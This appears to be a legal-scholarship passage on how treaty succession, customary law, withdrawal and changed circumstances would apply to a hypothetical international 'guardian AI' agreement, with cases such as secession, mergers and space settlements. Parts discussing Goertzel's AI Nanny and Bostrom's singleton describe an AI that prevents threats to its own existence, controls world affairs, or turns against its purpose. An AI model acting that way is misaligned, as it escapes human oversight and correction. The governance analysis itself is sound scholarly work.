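Ukraine could bargain over the warheads on its territory partly because no general rule of international law forbade it to have them. The International Court of Justice had stated in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, that a sovereign state's weapons are limited only by rules the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. A general rule, where one exists, binds a new state even if the state has not inherited or joined any treaty.

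Under Article 5 of the 1978 Convention, a successor state for which a treaty is not in force must still perform any obligation in it "to which it is subject under international law independently of the treaty". Kazakhstan, for instance, joined the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations in 1994, but it could not lawfully have jailed a foreign ambassador in 1992, because diplomatic immunity is also customary law.

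Eritrea separated from Ethiopia in 1993, and its officials maintained that the Geneva Conventions did not bind it. The two countries fought from 1998 to 2000, and Eritrea acceded to the conventions only in August 2000. After the war, an arbitral commission set up by both countries had to decide which rules had protected Ethiopian prisoners before Eritrea acceded. It found that Eritrea had not inherited the conventions, since it had consistently refused to, but held it to largely the same rules as customary law. Eritrea had refused to let the Red Cross visit prisoners, and argued that customary law did not include a right to do so. The commission disagreed, so in this case customary law included outside supervision as well as rules of conduct.

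### How a treaty rule becomes custom

Anyone who relies on a customary rule must separately establish a general practice and its acceptance as law (*opinio juris*). According to the International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), the practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not have lasted for any particular time. Statements count as practice, and inaction sometimes does too. Acceptance as law distinguishes a customary rule from a habit such as rolling out red carpets for visiting heads of state, which no government believes the law requires.

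The Commission describes three ways a treaty rule can match a customary one. The treaty may record a custom that already exists, or its drafting may settle a custom that was still emerging. States may also start following a new treaty rule more widely, believing that the law requires it, until it binds states that never joined the treaty. Article 38 of the 1969 Convention allows for a treaty rule "becoming binding upon a third State as a customary rule of international law".

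Denmark and the Netherlands tried to show in 1969 that a new treaty rule had spread in this way. They were dividing the North Sea bed with West Germany and wanted to use a method from a 1958 convention that West Germany had not ratified. The International Court of Justice set demanding conditions:

- The treaty provision must be of a kind that could form the basis of a general rule of law.
- Practice must be extensive and virtually uniform, and must include the states whose interests the rule specially affects.
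- The practice must show that states generally recognize a legal obligation.

The method did not qualify as customary law. Its drafters had proposed it hesitantly and partly as an experiment, and several of the boundaries cited as precedents were drawn by states that may only have been applying the convention.

This reasoning makes it difficult for a treaty that most states have joined to generate custom. Parties that comply with a treaty among themselves may only be keeping their promises, so the best evidence of custom is how they treat outsiders and how outsiders behave. If 150 states joined a guardian agreement, the conduct of the few dozen outside it could matter more than that of all the parties. Tribunals are not always so strict. The Eritrea–Ethiopia commission treated the nearly universal acceptance of the Geneva Conventions as support for their customary status.

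### Why custom binds new states from the first day

The International Law Association's Committee on Formation of Customary Law found in 2000 that no international court had released a state from a general customary rule merely because the state took no part in making it. Poland and India both argued cases before the world's main court without claiming any exemption as new states. The countries that emerged from the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia took different positions on their predecessors' treaties, but none suggested that it was not bound by customary law, and several wrote customary law into their constitutions.

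A state can sometimes avoid a customary rule as a *persistent objector*, by opposing the rule openly and repeatedly while it is forming. A state created after the rule formed could not have objected in time, and objecting later has no effect.

After decolonization, many governments found it hard to accept that existing customary law bound new states. *The Battle for International Law* (Bernstorff and Dann, 2019) describes how the number of states rose from 51 in 1945 to 144 in 1975, and how the new states challenged Western dominance of the legal order. European powers had shaped much of customary law while they ruled most of Africa and large parts of Asia, and had used some of it to justify that rule. A new state could fairly ask why it should obey laws that its people had been excluded from making.

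Some lawyers who base all international law on consent, among them the Soviet jurist Grigory Tunkin, held that a new state is free in theory to reject existing custom but chooses to accept it. If new states always accept it, however, their consent looks more like a formality. The Committee on Formation of Customary Law denied that each state's consent is necessary. Nobody can show that every older state agreed to diplomatic immunity or to the ban on piracy, yet those rules bind them all. New states also depend on custom, especially the rules that protect their equality and prohibit intervention in their affairs.

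The Committee's other reply is that new states can help to change the law. Regala (1969) examined the positions they took at UN conferences on the law of the sea, diplomatic immunities and treaties. They had some success. African and Latin American governments led the campaign for a 200-mile zone in which a coastal state controls fishing and other resources, and by 1985 the International Court of Justice had accepted the zone as customary law. But the former colonies had this influence because they soon made up a majority of the world's states. A single province that became independent today would have far less influence over existing rules.

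Even a majority of states may not have equal influence over customary law. The Indian scholar B. S. Chimni, whose criticism appears in TWAILR's *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, argues that rich countries can declare themselves "specially affected" and so make their practice count for more. The Committee conceded that the international system is "far from democratic", but insisted that great powers do not automatically count as specially affected. In fisheries, for example, the specially affected states include many small coastal ones. With AI, the few states able to build the most advanced systems would probably call themselves specially affected by a ban, and the rest could answer that a catastrophe would affect them just as much.

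### Peremptory rules

Two states can usually agree to set aside an ordinary customary rule between themselves, but not a *peremptory rule* (*jus cogens*), which states as a whole accept as allowing no departure. For instance, a treaty to trade in slaves would be void. A state also cannot exempt itself from a peremptory rule by persistently objecting to it. Only a later peremptory rule can change an existing one.

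The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) requires two kinds of acceptance. States must accept the rule as general law, and "a very large and representative majority" of them must also accept that nobody may depart from it. An annex names eight rules that the Commission had previously described as peremptory:

- the prohibition of aggression
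- the prohibition of genocide
- the prohibition of crimes against humanity
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law, which protect people in war
- the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid
- the prohibition of slavery
- the prohibition of torture
- the right of self-determination

The Commission does not claim that the list is complete. Some governments doubted whether it should have published one. The Netherlands saw no added value in it, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2021).

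Peremptory rules could also limit a guardian agreement. Under the Commission's conclusions, a treaty is void if it conflicts with such a rule when states conclude it, and an international organization's decision creates no obligation to the extent that it conflicts with a peremptory rule. A breakaway province would probably cite self-determination, but it would have to show that the agreement conflicted with that rule and did not just restrict the province's choices.

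### Genocide and nuclear weapons

The ban on genocide is both customary law and a peremptory rule. In December 1946 the UN General Assembly affirmed that genocide was a crime under international law. Two years later the parties to the Genocide Convention wrote that they "confirm" this, which suggests that they were recording an existing rule. In 1951 the International Court of Justice advised that the principles underlying the convention bind states even without a treaty. The court expressly recognized the ban as peremptory in 2006, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Rwanda.

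The ban on genocide remains law even though governments have committed genocide since 1948. The Committee on Formation of Customary Law explains that breaches do not end a custom as long as the offending state does not claim a legal right to act as it did. Governments accused of genocide instead deny the facts, or deny that the facts amount to genocide. More than 150 states have joined the Genocide Convention, and the ban also binds the few dozen that have not.

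In the case against Rwanda, the Court also held that the ban's peremptory rank did not give it jurisdiction. Rwanda had joined the convention but had rejected the clause that lets one party sue another. The Court dismissed the case without deciding whether Rwanda had violated the ban.

The ban on possessing nuclear weapons has not become customary law, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice found that even a ban on using them had not. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the International Law Commission recalls that the Court found states "profoundly divided" over whether this restraint reflected a legal duty. UN resolutions condemning use did not establish a customary ban, because many states had voted against them or abstained.

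Possession of nuclear weapons is an even harder case. Nine states have them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five of those as nuclear-weapon states. Another treaty, which bans possession, was adopted with 122 votes in 2017 and took effect in 2021, but none of the nine has joined it. On the day it was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said they would not accept any claim that it contributed to customary law. Russia and China joined a similar statement in 2018.

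For the ban to become customary law, the nuclear-armed states would at least have to stop defending possession as lawful, and most would probably have to disarm. Their allies would have to stop relying on the weapons for protection. States without nuclear weapons would also need to show that they regard abstaining as a general duty, not only a promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Peremptory status would then require most of the world to agree that no state could ever make an exception, even for its own survival.

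A ban on building dangerous AI systems would face the same obstacle if the leading AI states stayed outside it. If those states helped found the ban and insisted that it applied to everyone, it could become customary law much faster. A duty to accept one particular guardian AI would face the further problem that an obligation to cooperate with a named system is hard to turn into a general rule of law.

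### Who gets the seat

A new state may thus have duties that it neither inherited nor chose, but it does not usually inherit a place in the organization that administers them. Under Article 4, the 1978 Convention applies to treaties that set up international organizations, but "without prejudice to the rules concerning acquisition of membership", so a successor state must still be voted in if the organization admits members by vote.

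India became a founding member of the UN in 1945, while still under British rule. At partition in August 1947 it kept its seat, while Pakistan had to apply for membership. The British order on the two countries' international position gave India alone the membership of international organizations, but passed the rights and obligations under existing treaties to both countries.

Argentina's delegate objected that the UN should treat the two countries alike. Pakistan still applied, and the General Assembly admitted it on 30 September 1947. The Assembly's legal committee then agreed that a new state cannot claim membership until the UN has formally admitted it, even if its land and people had belonged to a member. An existing member does not lose its seat just because its borders or constitution change.

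New states still have to apply for UN membership rather than inherit it. The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia eventually had to join as a new member, and so did the Czech Republic and Slovakia, although both considered themselves already bound by Czechoslovakia's treaties. One reason for the rule is that existing members must judge whether each applicant is able and willing to carry out the obligations in the UN Charter. Another is that automatic inheritance would let a member multiply its votes by breaking up.

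Organizations can choose other rules, and some have linked membership to the old obligations. In 1992 the International Monetary Fund let each of Yugoslavia's five successors take over a share of the old membership, on conditions that included accepting a share of Yugoslavia's debts to the Fund. The International Labour Organization developed a practice in which new members declared on joining that they remained bound by the labour conventions already applied to their territory.

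Without such an arrangement, a new state can wait years for membership. Bangladesh broke away from Pakistan in December 1971 and applied to the UN the following year, but China vetoed its admission, and it did not become a member until September 1974. Until then, the customary ban on the use of force applied to Bangladesh as to every other state, but it could not vote in the General Assembly or stand for election to the Security Council.

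If a guardian agreement's ban on rival AI systems had become customary law, it would bind a province that seceded from a party as soon as the province became independent. Without a representative from the province, the council supervising the guardian might decide how to interpret the ban, what to inspect and when to intervene. Existing members could also make admission depend on accepting the rest of the agreement, including parts that no customary rule required.

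## What a treaty can say about successors, duration and exit

Much of the uncertainty about the province arises because most treaties have no clause on successor states. A guardian agreement could include one, stating that any new state formed from a party's territory becomes a party too. But Article 10 of the 1978 Convention gives such clauses less force than the drafters would want.

### Clauses about successor states

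Some treaties give a successor state the option of becoming a party. Under Article 10(1) of the United Nations text, the successor joins by sending a notice, following the treaty's own procedure if there is one. Other treaties provide that a successor "shall be considered as a party". Under Article 10(2), such a clause takes effect "as such" only if the successor expressly accepts it in writing. A state that consents in either way normally counts as a party from the date of the succession.

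The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 (GATT) had a clause close to the second kind. Once a colony gained control of its own trade relations, the colonial power could make a declaration, and the former colony was then "deemed to be a contracting party". In practice, the new governments decided whether to join this way. Many took years to decide, and existing members often kept applying the agreement to them in the meantime.

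Article 10(2) closely follows the general rule for states outside a treaty. Under Article 35 of the 1969 Convention, a treaty can create an obligation for such a state only if the parties intend it to and the state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. Although only 23 states have joined the 1978 Convention, this general rule would still apply to a guardian agreement because it is also customary law.

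A successor clause would still be useful, because it would bind the states that made it. They could promise in advance to admit any successor that accepted the agreement, so that none of them could later block a new state or demand concessions for admitting it. The clause could also set a deadline for the new state's answer, which the 1978 Convention does not do, but the new state would still be free to refuse.

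### Does Article 34 make the clause unnecessary?

Article 10(2) fits easily with the rest of the 1978 Convention in the case of a former colony, which starts with a clean slate anyway. It is harder to reconcile with the Convention's treatment of the province. If the guardian agreement contained no clause on successors, Article 34 would bind the province from independence. If the agreement expressly made successors parties, Article 10(2) would seem to require the province's written consent. A clause added to bind successors would then make it easier for the province to avoid being bound.

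The Convention's layout does not remove the conflict. Article 10 is among the general provisions, which apply to every kind of succession, while Article 34 is in the part on the uniting and separation of states. The province's lawyers could argue that the parties had chosen a special route for successors, which required written acceptance and replaced the general rule in Article 34. Article 34 does not apply where "the States concerned otherwise agree".

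The better reading is probably that the words "as such" limit only what the clause can do by its own force and do not affect any other rule that binds the new state. Article 34 would then bind the province, and the clause would add nothing to its obligations. The International Law Commission's reason for continuity supports this reading, since a province has the same part in making a treaty whether or not the treaty contains a successor clause. The exception for states that "otherwise agree" also fits poorly, because the province would be one of the states concerned and would not have agreed to anything.

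The drafters could still prevent the argument by adding a sentence saying that the successor clause does not displace any rule of international law under which the agreement continues in force. That sentence would preserve the agreement only to the extent that Article 34 does, and Article 34 may not be customary law where a province secedes and its parent state survives.

### The exits that a new state inherits

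Once a treaty is in force for a successor state, the ordinary rules apply to that state as they do to any other party, including the rules on leaving in the 1969 Convention. The Convention's draft, the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), has no provisions on succession because the Commission considered the subject better suited to a separate item on its agenda.

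Under Article 54, a party can leave in the way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. The province could therefore use a withdrawal clause that its parent state had negotiated, as Kazakhstan did when it gave notice to end the Soviet tax treaty with Canada. Without such a clause, it would need the consent of every other party, and any one of 150 could keep it in by refusing. Each break-up would also make the whole agreement harder to end by consent, since every new party would have to agree.

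An inherited withdrawal clause could cause two problems, each of which the drafters could settle in a sentence. The first would arise if the guardian agreement had a waiting period like that of the Paris Agreement on climate change, under which a party cannot withdraw in its first three years. The province might say that its parent had already served the waiting period, and the other parties might say that the period began again at independence. The second would arise if the parent had given a year's notice of withdrawal and the province separated six months later. The 1978 Convention has no article on whether the parent's notice would count for the province too.

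Under Article 56, a party is presumed unable to leave a treaty that has no clause on ending or leaving it. The exceptions are when the parties evidently meant to allow withdrawal or when the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In either case, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

Lawyers commonly cite alliances as treaties whose nature implies a right to withdraw, and boundary and peace treaties as ones whose nature does not. The Human Rights Committee put the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in the second group when North Korea tried to withdraw from it. A guardian agreement without an exit clause would probably belong there too, because its protection might fail if one capable state left. If the negotiating records showed that the drafters had considered a withdrawal clause and rejected it, no state could rely on the exception for treaties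 whose parties intended to allow withdrawal. This would include a successor state that had no part in the negotiations.

### When circumstances change

The last exit is Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances. It is the one a new state would find most tempting, since everything about its position seems to have changed. But its conditions are cumulative, and a state has to meet all of them:

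- The change must affect circumstances that existed when the parties made the treaty, and it must be fundamental.
- The parties must not have foreseen it.
- Those circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent.
- The change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed.

A state also cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach. Even with a valid claim, it must notify the other parties under Article 65 and normally wait at least three months before ending the treaty. If any of them objects, the parties must look for a peaceful settlement.

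Hungary pleaded a fundamental change of circumstances in the Danube dams case, arguing that the fall of communism, the project's worsening economics and new environmental knowledge had together changed the basis of its treaty with Czechoslovakia. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea. It found that political conditions were not closely enough linked to the treaty's purpose. It also did not accept that the new environmental knowledge had been completely unforeseen, especially as the treaty had clauses that let the parties take account of it. The court said that the stability of treaties requires that this plea succeed only in exceptional cases.

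The break-up of Yugoslavia produced one of the few successful claims that changed circumstances justified suspending a treaty. In November 1991 the European Community suspended its trade concessions to Yugoslavia, and a German wine importer, Racke, later challenged the higher duty it had to pay on wine from Kosovo. In 1998 the European Court of Justice upheld the suspension because the agreement had depended on peace in Yugoslavia and on institutions able to carry it out across the country, and by late 1991 neither remained. The ruling therefore rested at least as much on the war as on the prospect of new states. It is also narrow, since the court asked only whether the Community had made an obvious mistake, and the Community had suspended the concessions without ending the whole agreement.

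A succession alone is therefore not enough, as Dumberry expects under the similar exception in the 1978 Convention. The province's independence would change who governed the territory, but a ban on building rival AI systems would require the same conduct as before. A successor clause would make the plea harder still, because it would show that the parties foresaw new states.

A change in AI itself looks like a more promising ground. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that Article 62 might apply if a state outside an agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members. This would alter the bargain, since the members would be holding back while an outsider overtook them. But the argument would be difficult to make because, as Finke's own paper shows, people who design these agreements already worry about that event, so the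 parties could hardly claim that they had not foreseen it. They might do better to argue that the speed or manner of the change was unforeseen, though Hungary's experience is not encouraging. A guardian AI that began to act against its purpose would be a stronger case, unless the agreement already provided for such a failure.

### What two AI proposals would do

No published AI agreement would establish a guardian AI, but two recent proposals deal with duration and exit in some detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The treaty would ban the largest AI training runs, require monitoring of large groups of AI chips and restrict some research. It would also ban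 every party from developing superintelligence, so a guardian AI would be unlawful until the restrictions were lifted.

Article XV of the draft gives the agreement unlimited duration. A party may withdraw, with twelve months' notice, if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement's subject matter have jeopardized its supreme interests. During those twelve months, it must help the other parties certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI after it leaves. This includes transferring its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to approved control outside its territory, or making them permanently inoperable. A state that had left would still face action by the other parties if it tried to build superintelligence.

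The wording about extraordinary events comes from arms control and would suit a new state badly, because independence, though extraordinary, has nothing to do with AI. But the clause leaves the decision to the withdrawing state, so in practice the province could probably find an AI-related reason. The main obstacle is the duty to give up hardware. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this duty goes beyond what they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses, and justify it on the grounds that one departure could start a race.

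The draft has no clause on successor states or on how more states would join. It comes closest to the problem in its commentary on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but which many governments do not recognize as a state. The commentary suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound and accept inspections by special arrangement, as it does under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A breakaway province could do something similar while other governments were still deciding whether to recognize it.

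The omission would matter most when the agreement is amended. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect when the members of an Executive Council agree on them, and the council would begin with only the United States and China. The other parties could suggest amendments and attend review conferences every three years, but they would have no vote. A successor that inherited the agreement would therefore also be bound by any amendments those two countries later made.

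Finke asks how an agreement to limit AI should end. He surveyed nine earlier agreements, including the main nuclear treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the agreements on the ozone layer. None sets out conditions that would end the whole treaty, such as proof that the danger had passed. Their exit terms mostly cover a single state that wants to leave early.

Finke recommends a term of five years. During that time, a new organization would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits, considering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could leave sooner because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke would leave out this withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building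 frontier AI.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice a party must give | Who has given it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least to the end of 1936 | Two years, which ended the treaty for everyone | Japan, in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then extended indefinitely in 1995 | Three months | North Korea, though many parties dispute its withdrawal |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Unlimited | 90 days | Nobody |
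| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | One year, after the first three years | The United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | Twelve months, or longer during a war | Nobody |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | Twelve months, with removal of AI hardware | Not in force |
| Proposal by Finke | Five years, with a possible two more | Four months | Not in force |

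The two proposals set different notice periods because they guard against different dangers. Finke is concerned about an outside state that has just obtained enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues are concerned about the member that leaves, and want the others to have a year to disarm it. The second danger seems more serious for a guardian agreement. A working guardian would already be dealing with outside rivals, but a member that left at four months' notice might take part of the system's hardware with it.

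Finke argues for omitting a withdrawal provision partly by citing what he calls the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, compared with disputed withdrawals from other agreements. The treaty did restrain the building of large warships, but it had an end date, and Japan gave notice as soon as the terms allowed. It suggests that states may accept a commitment they cannot leave for about fourteen years, but it offers little evidence about whether they would accept one that lasts for eighty.

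### Choosing how long the agreement lasts

A guardian agreement of unlimited duration would not need periodic renewal, so governments could not wait for it to expire and developers could not prepare for its expiry. It would also bind more people who never agreed to it than a fixed-term agreement would. If it had no withdrawal clause, the province could leave only with every party's consent or under the narrow terms of Article 62. That might weaken the agreement in practice. Finke argues that states with no acceptable way out become more likely to break the rules, particularly where the other parties cannot physically stop them.

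Scher and colleagues mention technical ways to make leaving harder, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Such chips would make the law of succession matter less, because a new state's data centres would depend on the other parties from independence, whatever treaty obligations it had inherited. They would also give the parties that control the renewals great power over a new state that was legally free to leave.

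A fixed term limits how long any successor can be held to its predecessor's decision. Under Finke's five-year term, a reluctant province would usually only have to wait for the treaty to expire. But the treaty may expire before a replacement is ready, as START did in December 2009, fourteen months before its successor treaty took effect. Finke also warns that AI developers who expected the limits to lapse would spend the final months preparing to race. His short term suits a cap on computing power better than a guardian AI. A cap ends with the treaty, but a guardian would still exist, and someone would have to decide who controlled it or how to shut it down.

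The parties could instead renew their consent at intervals, perhaps once every 25 years, so that each generation had to decide. The treaty would then need a rule for states that gave no answer. Many International Labour Organization conventions open a one-year window for withdrawal every ten years, and a state that does not use it is bound for another ten. This keeps the agreement in force if states neglect it, and still gives a new government a set time when it can leave. If silence meant leaving, consent would be more genuine, but a state whose parliament was in crisis could leave by accident.

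Renewal would also reopen negotiations, and a state whose participation was indispensable could demand concessions each time, much as Ukraine did over START. The Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced this risk by letting a majority of the parties decide in 1995 how long to extend it, with the result binding on all of them. A guardian agreement could use the same method. A province that lost such a vote would again be held to a treaty against its will, though it would at least have taken part in the decision.

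None of these terms settles what happens when a new state appears. For that, the drafters would need a clause that lets any new state join by notice, without a vote by the existing members. The clause would apply whether the new state had been a colony, a province or part of a dissolved federation, so the state could join without first resolving a dispute over its classification. The clause would also have to cover membership of any organization that ran the guardian, or the new state might have the treaty's duties without a seat in that organization.

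A state that is free to join a treaty may also stay outside it. A new government that knew its participation was valuable could hold out for money or special terms. Another might join for the benefits and leave later. Scher and colleagues raise the concern that a country could join, build up a chip industry with the other parties' help and then withdraw, so their draft makes transfers of chip-making equipment harder to approve than sales of chips.

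The drafters could narrow the gap with promises from existing states alone. Each party could promise that, if part of its territory became independent, it would keep the AI facilities there shut down or under inspection until the handover. The other parties could promise to treat the new state as a member for its first two years, provided it applied the agreement in return. This resembles the arrangement Tanganyika offered in 1961, except that the existing parties would make the offer, and would do so before anyone needed it. The new state would still have to decide whether to join, but it could do so with inspectors in place and a seat already available.

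## How the rules would apply to a guardian AI agreement

A clause inviting new states to join a guardian agreement would settle who may enter it. Their obligations would depend on what the guardian does and for how long, and the published proposals differ on both.

### What people have meant by a guardian AI

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagined an "AI Nanny" about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work, and would help end disease and scarcity. Strong inhibitions would keep it from changing its own goals or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose. Within 200 years, a figure Goertzel picked for convenience, it would hand control of the world to a more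 intelligent AI.

Goertzel wanted a guardian to give humanity more time. He thought that nobody could stop technology from advancing, that small groups would be able to do more and more damage with it, and that they would become harder to monitor. A limited guardian seemed to him much easier to build than a superintelligence that would reliably turn out well. He also rejected a permanent ban on new technology, so his guardian would eventually step aside. His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, considers both a temporary guardian and one that holds superintelligence back forever.

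Critics told Goertzel that a guardian AI would require a world government, and he partly agreed. He wrote that either one party would install the system without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. A guardian agreement would depend on that cooperation. If one country installed the system on its own, a new state would have no treaty to inherit.

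The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the broader idea of a *singleton*, which he explained in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and control major features of its domain, including the allocation of territory. A world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. The machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and go almost unnoticed in daily life. Bostrom thought a singleton could prevent arms races, but warned that if it went bad, a whole civilization would too. Today, by contrast, people can leave a failing state, and other states can overtake it or intervene.

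A guardian AI could be limited to blocking rival AI systems, which would leave states free to govern themselves, split and merge. If the guardian were instead a full singleton, it could decide whether a province became independent at all, so the law of succession would matter only where the guardian let new states form. The model agreement below assumes the limited kind.

Other critics doubted that limits on the system would make it safe. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon thought that building a safe guardian would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a superintelligence with friendly goals, according to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*. In a comment on Althaus's forum post *LINK* (2011), Vladimir Nesov wrote that a guardian looked even harder to build, because its builders would also have to give it a specific task. Goertzel found this implausible, since his system would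 not keep redesigning itself. If the critics are right, a state that inherited the agreement would also inherit the risk of a faulty guardian that it had neither examined nor chosen.

### A model agreement and five cases

Suppose that 150 parties accept five duties:

- to build no rival superintelligence, and let nobody else build one on their territory
- to host part of the guardian's hardware at agreed sites
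- to admit inspectors to data centres and chip factories
- to help govern the system through a council, and pay a share of its costs
- to accept enforcement, including the guardian's disabling of prohibited systems on their territory

Suppose also that an international organization runs the guardian, and that the treaty has no clauses on successors, reservations or withdrawal. General law would then govern every question. The results are inferences, and some are much more certain than others.

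| Duty | Government overthrown | Province secedes | Dependency becomes independent | All parties merge | Space settlement becomes independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build no rival | Continues | Passes if Article 34 is custom | Only if it joins | Ends as a treaty duty | Only if it joins |
| Host hardware | Continues | Passes if Article 34 is custom; may pass with the land | Only if it joins, unless the duty passes with the land | Ends as a treaty duty | Only if it joins |
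| Admit inspectors | Continues | Passes if Article 34 is custom | Only if it joins | Ends as a treaty duty | Only if it joins |
| Govern and fund | Continues | Costs may pass; the seat needs admission | Only if it joins | Ends as a treaty duty | Only if it joins |
| Accept enforcement | Continues | Passes if Article 34 is custom | Only if it joins, perhaps with a reservation | Ends as a treaty duty | Only if it joins |
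| How sure the law is | Very | Disputed | Fairly | Little authority | Untested |

A ban on rival systems that had become customary law would bind every state in the table, whatever happened to the treaty.

**A party's government is overthrown.** The state is the same, so all five duties continue, and new rulers would break the treaty if they expelled the inspectors. It is less certain who would represent the state. After the army took power in Myanmar in February 2021, the ousted government's ambassador kept the country's UN seat for years. A state could have to accept inspections and pay money while its actual rulers were not represented on the council.

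**If a province secedes** and Article 34 reflects customary law, the whole agreement remains in force for the province, so it cannot keep the protection while refusing the inspectors. It would still have to negotiate its share of the costs and be admitted to the organization. If Article 34 does not reflect customary law, the province is bound only by the obligations it accepts, those under customary law, and any that attach to the territory.

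The hosting duty might pass differently if the parent had accepted it in a separate treaty covering only a site in the province. Article 34(1)(b) of the United Nations text would then pass the duty to the province alone, and Article 35 would release the parent. The other parties would lose an established host and get one whose police and power grid were a few months old. The province might argue that this radically changed the conditions for operating the treaty. That argument would be stronger here than against the ban on rival systems, because a secure site requires money and skilled staff, while the ban mostly requires the province to refrain from acting.

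**A dependent territory becomes independent.** The new state could refuse all five duties or join by notice. Article 21 would let it accept only part of the agreement if the agreement allowed this. It could also make reservations, which Article 20 permits if the agreement does not prohibit them and they are compatible with its object and purpose. For example, the new state might accept the ban and the inspections but exclude enforcement. The other parties could object, probably rightly, that this defeated the purpose of having a guardian, but a sentence in the agreement prohibiting reservations would avoid the dispute.

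**All the parties merge into one state.** Article 31 keeps the treaties of uniting states in force, but it assumes that at least one other state is still a party. Here none would be, and a state cannot owe a treaty duty to itself. The merged state could run the guardian under domestic law, and could change that law as its constitution allowed.

England and Scotland created a similar problem with their 1707 treaty of union. They promised to preserve certain Scottish institutions, but both states ceased to exist when they merged. In *MacCormick v Lord Advocate* (1953), the Scottish judge Lord Cooper doubted that the British Parliament was free to alter the treaty's fundamental terms. But he knew of no authority for a domestic court to decide whether the disputed government act complied with the treaty, least of all when the states that made it had merged. The promises survived as part of a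 constitution, but no other state remained that could insist on them.

The guardian agreement would be in more danger if the merged state later broke up. Article 34 passes on only treaties in force at the date of separation, and the guardian agreement would already have ended. None of the new states would inherit it, even those whose territory had belonged to a founding party. One small party could prevent this by staying out of the merger, because the merged state would still owe that party its duties under the agreement.

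**A settlement beyond Earth declares independence.** It is unclear whether this would be a succession, because the 1978 Convention's definition of succession refers to territory. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits states from appropriating any part of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by use or by occupation. A state that founded a town on Mars would therefore never have held the land as its territory. It would, however, have had jurisdiction over the structures it registered and the people in them, and responsibility for what its companies did there.

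The other parties could reply that the International Law Commission worded the definition to cover unusual cases such as mandates. That might not help them, because a community that a distant state administers without owning the land looks more like a dependent territory than a province, and a dependent territory starts with a clean slate. On either view, the agreement would bind the settlement only if the settlement joined. The settlement might not qualify as a state, since it is unclear how it could acquire territory on Mars without the appropriation that Article II prohibits.

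The gap left by a space settlement's independence could be serious. Bostrom noted that even a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach of Earth. While a settlement still belonged to a party, the agreement could require that party to keep the settlement's computers under inspection. After independence, inspectors would need the settlers' consent.

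### Is a host site a territorial regime or a foreign base?

An obligation to host the guardian could bind even a former colony without its consent if it counted as a territorial regime under Article 12. The best comparison is the Danube dams, a large fixed installation on which people outside the host country depended. A guardian's site could fit that description if it protected every party.

The difficult question is whether the duty attaches to the land. The International Law Commission's special rapporteur noted in a report that writers called such treaties "dispositive", "real" or "localised". The organization could move a data centre to another country, which is impossible with a river like the Danube. If the guardian ran equally well elsewhere, the new state could argue that the duty had depended on its predecessor's willingness to host it and had little to do with the land.

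The exclusion of foreign military bases in Article 12(3) raises another problem. It would be hard to call a building full of sensors a base, but a site from which the guardian disabled computers in other countries, with foreign guards and immunity from local courts, would look much like one. Like a base, it would also expose the host to retaliation. Supporters could answer that the hardware serves all the parties rather than a single foreign power, but a new state that had not yet joined the organization might still regard it as foreign.

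Drafters could divide the duty in two. A rule against damaging the site or using it to build a rival system would resemble the ban on fortifying Åland, so there would be a stronger case that it passes with the land. Duties to supply power, admit foreign staff and defend the site would resemble a garrison agreement, so it would be safer to get the new state's consent to them.

Scher and colleagues mention another possible arrangement, in which parties move key AI infrastructure to third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew from the agreement. This would deter withdrawal, but if a host country broke up, several governments' hardware could end up in a state that had made no commitments to them.

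### Could an AI be a party to the treaty?

If the guardian itself were a party, the agreement might seem able to survive a merger of all the states, but the province's position towards the other states would not change. The 1978 Convention covers only treaties between states, as does the International Law Commission's draft on the law of treaties. Under Article 3, however, the Convention still governs relations between states that are parties to an agreement that also includes "other subjects of international law", such as international organizations. Article 3 also preserves any rules that apply to such agreements under general law.

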